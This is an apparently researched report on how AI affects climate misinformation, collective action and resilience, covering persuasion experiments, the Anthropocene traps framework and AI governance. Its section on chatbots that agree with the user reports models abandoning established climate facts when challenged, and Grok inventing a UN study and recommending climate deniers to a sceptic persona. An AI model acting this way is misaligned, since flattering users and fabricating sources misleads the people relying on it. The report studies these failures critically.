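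Unpleasant emotions aren't necessarily bad for climate action either. In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, 5,167 people read a distressing text about the effects of climate change. They became more angry, anxious, afraid and guilty, and those whose negative emotions rose tended to support climate policies more and do more for the climate online. A feed full of frightening but true stories might therefore help, at least for a while. Years of such stories could lead to despair, which may have a different effect, and a study that used a single text can't test for that.

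According to *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, pictures that viewers mistook for photographs did not meaningfully raise support for climate action, and support fell when viewers suspected, without being told, that AI had made the images. Campaigners therefore have little to gain from passing off AI-generated disaster images as real. The finding also suggests, though the study did not test this, that people who have learned to suspect every dramatic picture may ignore a real one.

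### What it takes to change a mind

People don't readily change their views on climate after reading one message. In an experiment in *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, a text denying climate change raised average scepticism to 2.96, compared with 2.66 among people who read about volcanic ash. The gap is about a fifth of the typical spread within each group, so the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely.

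Conversation may persuade people better than a written text, and AI offers something new because a chatbot can answer each person's own objections at almost no cost. Most of the large experiments concern political topics other than climate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports one with 5,198 people, in which a chatbot shifted attitudes to immigration about as much as a video of a teacher telling a personal story. The researchers had chosen that video because it had worked well before, so matching it is a substantial result, but campaigns can already show videos to millions of people.

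*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side shifted people's views at least as much as political advertising commonly does, while models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect. A chatbot's built-in leanings may therefore matter less than who gives it a goal.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) looked for the settings that make models most persuasive. In those settings the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent. This means six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. A prompt that raised the share of inaccurate claims did not significantly increase persuasion, and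 settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Someone arguing for the phosphorus limit would apparently lose little persuasive power by sticking to the facts. But a company or campaign that trains a model only to persuade risks making it less accurate too.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots can also give false answers to people who want accurate information. Simon and colleagues' argument about demand does not cover this case well, because these people were not looking for misinformation.

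In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, an audit of up to 33 leading AI models in 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90 percent of neutral questions correctly but frequently dropped established facts when the user disagreed (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026).

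An earlier test by the campaign group Global Witness found a similar problem when users described themselves before asking anything. The Nerve reports that investigators invented two users. ChatGPT, MetaAI and Grok all gave reasonably reliable answers to "April Peters", who trusted scientists and mainstream news. ChatGPT and Grok gave very different answers to "Harry Smith", a vaccine sceptic. Grok recommended a list of climate deniers to him as truth-tellers and made up a UN study. According to Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), Grok also called people attending a UN climate conference "globalist parasites".

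Two invented users are too few to show how often this happens, and companies have since replaced the models. The UNESCO audit is larger and more recent, and it supports the same conclusion. Neither study measured whether real users push back this way or what they believe afterwards. A chatbot that gives in to a sceptic may leave that person's views unchanged. The harm would be a missed chance to correct them, which is less dramatic than changing someone's mind but could matter if people come to use chatbots to settle arguments.

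This failure differs from the algorithmic monoculture that people fear with fertilizer software. A thousand farms using one model make the same mistake, but an agreeable chatbot may confirm whatever mistake each resident already holds. That could be worse for the council with the polluted lake, because residents would have no shared version of events to start negotiating from. Chatbots can also spread the same mistake to everyone, because a company that adjusts one model changes the answers all its users get. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes Grok answers that stressed extreme rhetoric on both sides, unlike those of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

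### Dialogue as a remedy

Chatbots can also persuade people to hold more accurate beliefs. The best-known experiment, by Thomas Costello and colleagues, asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot respond politely to their reasons. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the researchers had the model persuade without giving counterevidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the effect comes from how researchers measure belief.

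Czarnek and colleagues applied the method to climate change in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. They recruited 1,947 people who had some reservation about climate change or climate action, such as a belief that the causes are natural or that climate policy would hurt the economy. A conversation with the AI about that reservation weakened it, including among Republicans, while a standard message about the scientific consensus did not. The conversation also made people more willing to accept sacrifices. After a month, 35 to 40 percent of the effect remained.

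An Australian study was less encouraging. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* calls its effects small, inconsistent and prone to fade, and *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had vanished after two weeks. The Australian researchers measured general scepticism, whereas Czarnek and colleagues measured each person's main reservation, which a few well-chosen facts could probably shift more easily. If corrections fade this quickly, one-off falsehoods presumably do too, so repeated contact would matter more than any single conversation, which would favour whatever people use every day, such as a social media feed.

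*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* also reports that the dialogues do not make people better at spotting the next falsehood on their own. Warning people in advance has not worked well either. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a trial of six kinds of preparatory message, none of which detectably raised belief in climate change. Average belief was already about 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, which left limited room for it to rise.

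The sceptics' point about demand applies to corrections as well as lies. Researchers pay the participants in these trials, and few climate sceptics will let a chatbot correct them for free. To address this problem, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*, had a language model reword the headlines of climate articles so that sceptics would expect to disagree with them less, without changing the facts. Sceptics then engaged with the articles more. Publishers could do this now, without persuading anyone to talk to a chatbot.

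### From beliefs to cooperation

Correcting people's beliefs may not get them to act together. Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate, and had some of them discuss with a specialized chatbot which personal actions cut emissions most. These participants ranked the actions more accurately than people who got no help, but not significantly more accurately than people who searched the web. Their support for climate policy did not rise, and neither did their willingness to join collective action compared with the group that did nothing. Policy support was already high in every group, so the trial was less able to detect an increase in it than a gain in knowledge.

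In theory, even a small loss of trust might sometimes matter a great deal. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) assumes that each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose the first of ten farmers around the lake will cut fertilizer use whatever the others do, the second will cut once one neighbour has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up cutting. But if a rumour about cheating makes the second farmer wait for two neighbours instead of one, only the first farmer cuts.

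Most groups are less fragile than this. Suppose that two of the ten were willing to start, two more would start after one neighbour did, and the other six were as before. If the rumour made any one of the first four wait for one more neighbour, all ten would still end up cutting. Average opinion is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Researchers would need to know how many people are waiting for others and where gaps could stop action from spreading, which studies of climate misinformation rarely measure.

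Emergencies provide the most direct evidence that false claims can interfere with a response. Daume (2024) reviewed the research in *Online misinformation during extreme weather emergencies* and distinguished two kinds of harm. Misinformation can disrupt rescue and relief in the short term, and can shape what people think about climate change long afterwards. CCDH's *Extreme Weather* (2025) describes an American case of the first kind, involving false claims that migrants were getting aid ahead of disaster victims. Police arrested an armed man who had threatened staff of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, near a relief site, and CCDH attributes his radicalization to such claims.

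CCDH also looked at 100 viral posts on each of three major platforms. PreventionWeb reports that 98 percent of the posts on Meta's platforms, 99 percent on X and all of those on YouTube had no fact-check or corrective note. Because the sample included only viral posts, it can't show how common false claims were. The sample also did not depend on AI-made content. People wrote many damaging falsehoods themselves, and the platforms' software distributed them, which fits the sceptics' view that distribution matters more than production.

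### Why call it systemic?

The Stockholm researchers class misinformation, such as a false story about a hurricane, with cascades and lost resilience because it affects how well a society can notice and respond to every other risk.

Distrust does the most harm to problems that need the earliest action, such as those driven by slow variables. Residents can't see phosphorus building up in a lake's sediment, so they have to trust what others tell them years before the water changes. In the one-equation lake model, suppose the phosphorus load has reached 0.100 and grows by 0.001 a year. If the council holds it there, the water stays clear. If an argument about whether the data are fake delays the decision by three years, the load reaches 0.103, just past the point where the clear state disappears. Once the lake has turned murky, the town has to cut the load by about 13 percent to get clear water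 back. Even if residents settle the argument in the fourth year, the lake might stay murky for decades.

Distrust can also make separate defences fail together. A person who decides that a government agency lies about floods may also ignore its fire warnings and fishing quotas. Daume found that misinformation during emergencies merges different areas of public interest and crosses regions and periods, as when a hurricane becomes a story about migration. This is evidence that stories spread from one subject to another, but it is less certain that disobedience does too. Disobedience would have to spread this way to justify the word "systemic" in the strict sense. Without that requirement, the label could apply to anything that makes societies worse at making decisions, including bad schools and the closure of local newspapers.

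According to Stakeholders' *COP31 alerta sobre los riesgos de los chatbots de IA* (2026), countries were deadlocked over money, fossil fuels and adaptation when COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, entered its second week in November 2026, and some delegations questioned the role of the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate. EDMO's *The COP31 failure, and how climate disinformation makes us numb* (2026) describes the conference as having collapsed. It would take very good evidence to blame AI for more than a small part of this, because governments that earn money from oil had reasons to obstruct climate talks long before AI could generate fake posts.

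### Information integrity at the climate summits

Governments had begun negotiating over the reliability of climate information a year earlier. At COP30 in Brazil, they included it in a decision under the UN climate convention for the first time, according to COP30's *Information Integrity*. A separate declaration signed in Belém supported independent media and transparent advertising. The text of the declaration published by COP30 also supported commitments on information integrity in the convention's programme for public education and participation.

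In Antalya, the UN, UNESCO and Brazil launched a set of priorities on AI, asking AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information, publish the results, and disclose their energy, carbon, water and land footprints. According to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026), they also urge governments to include information integrity in their AI strategies and climate plans. Germany has committed a little over $2.2 million to the wider initiative for research and public awareness. A related charter calls for transparency about where advertisements appear, so that companies can stop accidentally funding climate denial.

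The priorities are voluntary. Wrobleski (2026), in *Na COP31, a informação também está em disputa*, reports that negotiators in the formal talks instead removed measures against climate disinformation from the draft plan for that same education programme after Russia, Saudi Arabia and Paraguay objected. By 19 November information integrity had also disappeared from the draft of the conference's main decision.

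If companies did publish the assessments, the most useful data would be about exposure: how many people see AI-made climate falsehoods, how often the recommender suggested them, and how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer in real conversations. Only the companies have these numbers. Outside researchers could then compare regions or periods with different exposure and check whether support for a policy, or compliance with an evacuation order, also differed.

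## AI in the Anthropocene traps framework

*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) lists fourteen "Anthropocene traps", global practices that began as an advantage, became harmful and are now hard to leave. AI is on the list as "technological autonomy", and misinformation is a separate entry. Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre drew up the list to find out whether societies might have locked themselves into the present polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse.

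### From seabirds to societies

The idea of a trap comes from biology. An animal is in an evolutionary trap when people have changed its surroundings so that a behaviour it still prefers now lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing. For example, seabirds eat floating plastic because they can't tell it from plankton, and insects fly towards lamps.

Survival and reproduction are a poor measure of how human societies are doing, so Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also use well-being, which includes material conditions, such as access to sanitation and health care, and how satisfied people are with their lives. Someone who eats too much sugar because it is now everywhere is in a trap as an individual, but an Anthropocene trap has to extend over several continents.

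The comparison with animals is less exact at this scale. A biologist can offer birds plastic and plankton and record which they pick, but there is only one global society, so nobody can run such a test on it. Biologists can also identify the cue that misleads the seabird, whereas the framework gives each trap an indicator and a mechanism but no cue. For automation, the cue could be the immediate saving on wages, which a firm can't use to predict how dependent it will be on the software in ten years.

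A phenomenon has to meet three criteria to count as a potential trap. It must have grown out of something that worked well at first. It must show signs of harming well-being worldwide, or researchers must have hypothesized that it will. And it must have a mechanism that, once it sets in, makes the harm harder to escape. Because hypothesized harm is enough to meet the second criterion, AI can be listed as a potential trap before anyone has measured the harm.

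### How a trap closes

Traps develop in four phases, and the standard example is antibiotic resistance. In the first phase, initiation, researchers discovered drugs that cured deadly infections. During scaling, hospitals and livestock farms came to rely on these drugs, and people used up one class after another. During masking, resistance spread between countries while people took antibiotics for granted and poor monitoring delayed the response. In the last phase, trapping, some bacteria may resist every available drug, yet medicine can no longer do without antibiotics. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a million extra deaths from resistance.

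The Anthropocene traps framework includes five mechanisms that can close a trap. Constraints arise when a system lacks the variety it needs to adapt, as when farms everywhere have little response diversity. A tipping point works like the threshold of the shallow lake. Conflict keeps a trap closed when countries or companies each do well enough as they are and can't agree on a way out. Permanence means that a technology is unlikely to disappear entirely once invented. A scale mismatch separates an action from its consequences in space or time, so the people responsible don't notice the harm.

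Modellers usually represent a trap as a stable state, such as a lake that stays murky. Antibiotic resistance never settles into a stable state, because people keep introducing new drugs and bacteria keep evolving resistance to them. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest modelling traps like this as stable trajectories, or paths that are hard to leave, but they don't build such a model.

In the table, the first five traps come from the growth of societies and the connections between them, the next five from technology, and the last four from mismatches of scale. The phases run from 1 (initiation) to 4 (trapping).

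| Trap | In brief | Mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Specialized systems become vulnerable to shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
| Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth system past tipping points | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
| Division | Unstable global cooperation raises the risk of conflict | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
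| Contagion | Global connections spread diseases and other shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Infrastructure lock-in | Societies keep harmful infrastructure because they have paid for it | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Chemical pollution | Persistent compounds do long-term harm | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
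| Technological autonomy | Automated systems become misaligned with human needs | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| Dis- and misinformation | Digital technology spreads falsehoods | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| Short-termism | Short-term benefits win over long-term ones | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Overconsumption | Buyers live far from the damage that production does | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
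| Biosphere disconnect | City dwellers lose awareness of the ecosystems they need | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| Loss of local social capital | Digital contact displaces local ties | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that twelve of the traps could be in the trapping phase, but four of these may have reached only the masking phase. The Beijer Institute's *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024) omits this qualification and says that twelve are in an advanced state. It also fairly describes the study as a "first scoping effort".

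### Technological autonomy

The short entry on technological autonomy describes how reliance on automation can backfire if systems become misaligned with human needs. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues see this as a late result of a loop in which people respond to a problem with a new technology, the technology has unintended consequences, and people respond to those with more technology. Suppose a town's lake turns murky because farm software recommended too much fertilizer. The council buys a monitoring system, which produces more alerts than its staff can read, so it buys a second system to sort them. The town now depends on three systems without ever having planned to.

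"Misaligned" could mean that a system does something its developers never intended, or that it does what they wanted but harms other people, as when fertilizer software raises yields and pollutes a river. The entry covers both, although the remedies are different.

The indicator for this trap is the growth of AI and robotics, including investment and new products such as generative AI and self-driving cars. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a guide to the framework for general readers, reports that AI investment grew from about $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade. This is good evidence that AI is scaling, but it doesn't measure harm, because investment would also grow if every system served human needs perfectly. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues say that many effects of AI are largely unknown, though researchers have studied how it amplifies social biases.

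Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judge that technological autonomy makes eight of the other traps worse. Globaia, which did not take part in the study, names five: existential technology, division, disinformation, short-termism and the loss of local social capital. The evidence for these links varies. Generative AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but the supply of falsehoods was never the main limit on their influence. Automated feeds take up time people could spend with neighbours, though the study's evidence for political polarization is a correlation with social media use in many countries. The link to short-termism is easiest to see in ecosystem management, where an algorithm rewarded for steady yearly output can make a later collapse more likely.

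Simplification isn't among Globaia's five, but resilience researchers have more theory about it than about any other effect. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference, gives the example of drones that reduce pesticide use. Most small farmers can't get them, so the drones favour large farms and speed up the shift to monocultures, which need a lot of pesticide. The drones would look successful in a trial that measured only pesticide per field. It is as hard to prove that drones speed up this shift as it is for other farm technology.

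### When leaving costs more every year

The irrigation software that illustrated the German framework can also show how automation and short-termism could combine to form a trap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software saves the farmers of a dry district €100,000 a year. The yearly harm from falling groundwater starts at zero and grows by €10,000 a year, so by year 10 it equals the yearly saving. As the people who know how to irrigate without the software retire, the cost of going back to the old methods rises by €50,000 a year.

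Suppose the council will drop the software once the losses avoided over its planning period exceed the cost of going back, and that dropping the software ends the harm. A council that plans ten years ahead drops it in year 12, when going back costs €600,000 and avoids €650,000 in losses. A council that plans four years ahead never drops it, because each year the losses it could avoid over the next four years grow by €40,000, while the cost of going back grows by €50,000. If the district trained enough people to keep that cost at €200,000, even the four-year council would drop the software in year 14.

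The district is trapped because it has lost its alternative, which is closer to what the framework calls a constraint than to permanence. Permanence alone doesn't force anyone to keep using a technology. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but governments phased out almost all production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, helped by the availability of substitutes. For AI, whether people can still do the work without it therefore matters more than whether they could forget how to build it.

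### Three people and 182 pairs

The traps came out of exercises at one institution, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, between 2020 and 2022. First, 28 employees answered a questionnaire and named 61 processes that shape the Anthropocene. Four seminars on evolution followed, with speakers from inside and outside the centre. Ten people who co-wrote the paper then proposed traps in writing. Two half-day workshops turned the proposals into the final fourteen, and the second workshop included some people who had not proposed any traps.

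Three authors then judged how each of the 14 traps affects the other 13, a total of 182 pairs, and consulted other authors when they disagreed. They found 87 non-neutral effects, most of them amplifying. Four traps had eight amplifying effects each: technological autonomy, division, short-termism and overconsumption.

The published figures are inconsistent. The text gives 83 amplifying and 6 dampening effects, a total of 89, but also describes them as 95 and 5 percent of the 87, which would fit 83 and 4. According to the abstract, 45 percent of all 182 pairs are amplifying and 3 percent dampening, which fits 81 and 6 or 82 and 5. Globaia's figures, 93 and 7 percent of the 87, fit only 81 and 6. A recount of the interactions documented in the paper's supplement should show which figures are correct. Most of the effects are amplifying on any of these counts.

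The scale is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Its five steps are dampening, likely dampening, neutral or uncertain, likely amplifying, and amplifying. They describe the direction of an effect and how confident the scorers were, but not its size, so a trap with a slight effect on eight others ranks above one with a severe effect on two. The 95 remaining pairs also combine effects that the scorers thought were neutral with effects they were unsure about. The ten lower-ranking traps average about five amplifying effects each, so a few changed scores could alter which traps rank highest.

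Other experts might well score the pairs differently. The article doesn't report how often the three scorers agreed before they discussed their answers, and even a reported rate would need to be compared with chance. If two teams each picked 48 percent of the pairs at random as non-neutral, they would agree on about half of all pairs, so 75 percent agreement would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The phases are uncertain too. Globaia puts infrastructure lock-in at 3 and overconsumption at 3–4, each half a step lower than in the paper.

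### Are there really fourteen?

Some traps amplify others almost by definition. The paper describes short-termism as reinforcing other traps, and overshoot as caused by continued material growth. The scorers were therefore likely to find such effects.

A single technology can also appear in several traps. A social media feed that chooses posts automatically is an example of technological autonomy. It also spreads misinformation, and polarization on social media is the indicator for the loss of local social capital. Three amplifying links between these traps may therefore partly reflect the same feed. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the structural traps as by-products of the processes behind the others and don't claim that the traps are independent. Because of this overlap, the share of amplifying pairs is weak evidence of how strongly the world's crises reinforce one another.

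The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* avoids part of this problem by examining how AI affects all fourteen traps. It concludes that AI may improve information gathering, efficiency and ecological research, but also strengthen growth-for-growth, infrastructure lock-in, arms races and people's disconnection from the biosphere. This is probably the better way to use the framework, since AI is a general technology and much of its harm could come through traps that existed before it. Anyone using it this way would have to drop technological autonomy as a separate trap, or define it more narrowly, to avoid counting AI twice.

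### What would count against it

The four phases help explain how people become trapped by a technology. People adopt it because its benefits come early and nearby, and they miss the costs because these come later or elsewhere. By the time the costs are obvious, people have reorganized their work around the technology. Each step is plausible and has good examples. For technological autonomy, however, the framework mostly names a worry, because it doesn't specify which human needs are at stake or how to recognize when people are trapped.

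The exercise was also designed to find traps, and it didn't examine useful technologies that spread worldwide and did little harm, or harmful ones that people gave up without much trouble. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often the early phases lead to the last one. Researchers could test the model by taking a hundred technologies that were widespread in 1950 and having people assign each one a phase using only evidence available in 1970. If the technologies placed in the masking phase turned out no harder to give up later than the rest, the model would be wrong.

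Pérez-Ortiz derives a more testable claim from the framework about "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about the goals and every intervention changes the system. Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI optimized for efficiency or another narrow objective, without regard for wider feedbacks, is more likely to destabilize such a system than to stabilize it.

Self-driving cars illustrate how this might be tested. Pérez-Ortiz cites one estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 percent on average, and others that easier travel would increase household driving by 2 to 47 percent. If both effects apply to the same cars, total operating emissions could fall by 19 percent or rise by 16 percent. The effects cancel out when people drive 27 percent more. More driving would become a trap if people bought homes farther from work and could no longer manage without the long drive. Without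 such a change, even a large increase would not necessarily be a trap, since people could cut back again.

Pérez-Ortiz's proposed test doesn't quite match the claim. It compares conventional AI with AI designed around its wider effects, and the claim would count as refuted if the second kind did no better at, for example, limiting rebound effects. But the two kinds could perform equally because both do harm, or because neither does. Comparing places that use AI with similar places that don't, as Pérez-Ortiz recommends elsewhere in the paper, would test the claim more directly.

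### Ways out

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call the ability to get out of traps "evolvability". In biology, the word means an organism's ability to evolve in response to new circumstances. For societies, they divide it into five capacities: recognizing traps and setting goals for leaving them, measuring progress and looking ahead, reorganizing institutions, preparing for surprises, and handling conflict. They add that any solution may create a new trap. To help people cooperate worldwide, they suggest a shared story in which the Earth is the common friend and the hostility of outer space is the common enemy.

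Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and Maniatakou (2024), in *Navigating the polycrisis*, examined whether capacities that resilience researchers had already identified would be enough. According to Globaia's account of this work, ten of the traps threaten 18 of the 23 capacities. Only one capacity, the ability to choose which innovations deserve support, directly addresses technological autonomy. Three others, including the ability to make sense of a problem, have an ambiguous relationship with it. The capacities come from lists published in 2003 and 2014, before today's AI existed. The gap could therefore mean that societies are badly prepared for AI, but it may have more to do with the age of the lists.

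### Has AI moved to the next phase?

In 2023, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues placed technological autonomy between scaling and masking. They wrote that people were paying more attention to the risks of AI and robotics, but that signs of many coming failures might still be hidden. Globaia gives the same range and marks masking as the current position.

Scaling is clear, at least for chatbots, which even farmers now commonly consult. Masking is harder to judge. Researchers regularly publish AI's failures, so these are hardly hidden, but the framework's definition also requires that people leave the early signs unaddressed. Globaia argues that documented failures rarely change how companies deploy AI. Some failures on farms are also literally hidden, such as nitrogen losses that yield monitors do not detect.

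A system is in the trapping phase only if changing course has become extremely difficult. In the American farm surveys, the use of precision tools has fallen and most farmers still make their own decisions, which suggests that farming has not reached that point. By the paper's general definitions, AI in farming therefore belongs in phase 3 at most. Industries that have lost the staff who did the work by hand could be further along.

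Anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published it, but Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues must have required more than that for permanence, because they placed AI at 2–3 even though developers had already published models before 2023. A clearer criterion, taken from the irrigation example, would be whether the cost of doing without the software is rising faster than the losses people would avoid by giving it up. Farm agencies could estimate that cost by asking a sample of farms every few years to plan a season without the software, and recording how much outside help they needed.

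## What resilience researchers propose for governing AI

Companies, governments and international organizations have written many sets of principles for "responsible" AI that focus mostly on people. Galaz and colleagues (2021) searched 186 of these documents for keywords and found that words for core ethical principles appeared far more often than words for sustainability. They also looked at technical standards and proposed laws, and concluded that these concentrated on risks to individuals and rarely dealt with systemic risks to ecosystems.

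Galaz and colleagues call their keyword count rough and imperfect. It adds up mentions, so one long document that repeats "fairness" 200 times counts as much as a hundred documents that use it twice. It also doesn't separate binding duties from passing remarks. Some principles could protect ecosystems without mentioning them. For example, they note that rules on bias and transparency could push developers to make forestry software explainable and adaptable to a changing climate.

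A better measure is the share of documents that address the subject at all. Drawing on three earlier studies, Pérez-Ortiz reports that only 16 to 26 percent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. This supports the same conclusion as the Stockholm count, but one of the studies dates from 2019, so we can't tell from this range whether anything has changed since that count.

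### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

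A voluntary code of practice from 2025 helps developers comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and could count ecological collapse among them as a harm to society as a whole.

The Act defines systemic risk by what a single powerful model can do, while resilience researchers look for it in the connections among many users and ecosystems. A small fertilizer model that led a thousand farms to make the same mistake at once would fall outside the Act's definition, even if it pushed every lake in the region towards its threshold.

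Elsewhere, the Act lists environmental protection among its purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment, even if the AI system causes it indirectly. But the duty to report such incidents falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the definition of a safety component covers only danger to people or property. A system can also count as high-risk if it appears on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in water and electricity supply but not advice to farmers.

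The rules for high-risk systems have also been slow to take effect. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. It added two prohibited practices and withdrew nothing already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The rules were postponed partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

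The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where sector-specific law takes precedence and only a few of the Act's own articles apply, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. A weeding robot presumably counts as machinery, so its AI would come mainly under machinery law. That isn't necessarily worse for ecosystems, because EU machinery law already has environmental requirements for pesticide sprayers.

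In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The delay satisfies neither Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, nor resilience researchers, who want it to cover more of them.

### Earth alignment

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any AI system should be developed and used to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind. This principle, "Earth alignment", goes further than "do no harm" because it includes actively using AI for this purpose. Galaz is a co-author. Microsoft, where Luers works, helped convene the workshop that led to the idea.

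A strongly aligned system has to meet three criteria throughout its life. It should speed up the change to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. It should give people fair access to AI tools without concentrating power. And it should support social cohesion, trust and reliable information.

A fertilizer service would meet the first criterion if farmers used less fertilizer in total, even if they spent the savings on expanding their farms. It would fail the second if only large farms could afford it, or if one company came to control the region's farm data. Gaffney and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree, but they don't explain how to rank a service that does well on one criterion and badly on another.

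Gaffney and colleagues want governments to consider classing an AI application as high or unacceptable risk if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. Companies would have to report their environmental impact, including the effects of their business models and of misinformation. The researchers also suggest that governments may need to restrict social media designs that feed polarization, and that companies should ask whether an advertising-funded service can be compatible with lower emissions.

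Like the EU's definition, the risk test misses harm that builds up across many models. No single fertilizer model could foreseeably destabilize the Earth system, so each would pass even if together they did serious damage. A regulator would need to assess a whole class of tools, or everything that drains into one lake.

The Exponential Roadmap Initiative, co-founded by Owen Gaffney, has already turned the principle into advice for companies. Its *AI aligned with the planet* describes the principle as requiring AI to fit a goal of halving emissions every decade, or cutting them by about 7 percent a year. The original article contains no such target. The target makes the principle easier to check, but a company could meet it while its software simplified farmland or polluted rivers. Galaz wants more than voluntary guidance, and argues in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development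 with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) that AI's benefits for sustainability will not materialise without more transparency, oversight and regulation.

### Checks before and after release

The German assessment by Schön and colleagues traces environmental harm from concentrated power to damaged ecosystems and ends by proposing four measures. First, developers would have to assess a model's whole life cycle and systemic risks before release or large-scale use, and weigh its social benefits against environmental harm and injustice. Second, independent checks would replace companies' own reports. Third, a precautionary global framework would treat AI as infrastructure with planetary consequences. Fourth, more people would get access to data and models, and a say in how others use them.

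The waste-sorting interviews show why independent checks matter. The machine learning lead at a robotics company said that safety rules require a cage around the robot, but no rule covers how accurately it sorts. The buyer provides the final control by sending back badly sorted loads. Farmers likewise notice a poor harvest, but nitrogen that reaches a river can't be returned like a bad load. The same expert saw a big opening for a scanner rigged to label everything a plant burns as unrecyclable, because the plant's owner wants that result.

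Assessment before release is harder because systemic harms are, according to Schön and colleagues, emergent and difficult to quantify. A robotics researcher told them that recycling plants learn what a sorting robot can do only by testing it on site for some time. A developer could therefore complete the required form honestly and still miss the system's main effect.

Pérez-Ortiz's "planet-centered AI" deals with this better because the checks continue after release. Before building anything, a team maps the system the model will affect and writes down how the model's output should change decisions and what might go wrong. It compares the model with simpler methods and with using no AI at all. It also looks for rebound effects and failures that would happen together, using simulations where possible. After release, the team monitors the effects on people and ecosystems, and withdraws or changes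 the model if those effects exceed limits it set in advance.

Projects need the full procedure only when people disagree about the goals and nobody understands the system well. If disagreement is the only difficulty, Pérez-Ortiz wants the trade-offs made visible. If the only difficulty is poor understanding of the system, developers should test against several possible futures. Ordinary methods are enough for pointing a wind farm's turbines in the best direction, because the goal is clear and the physics is well understood.

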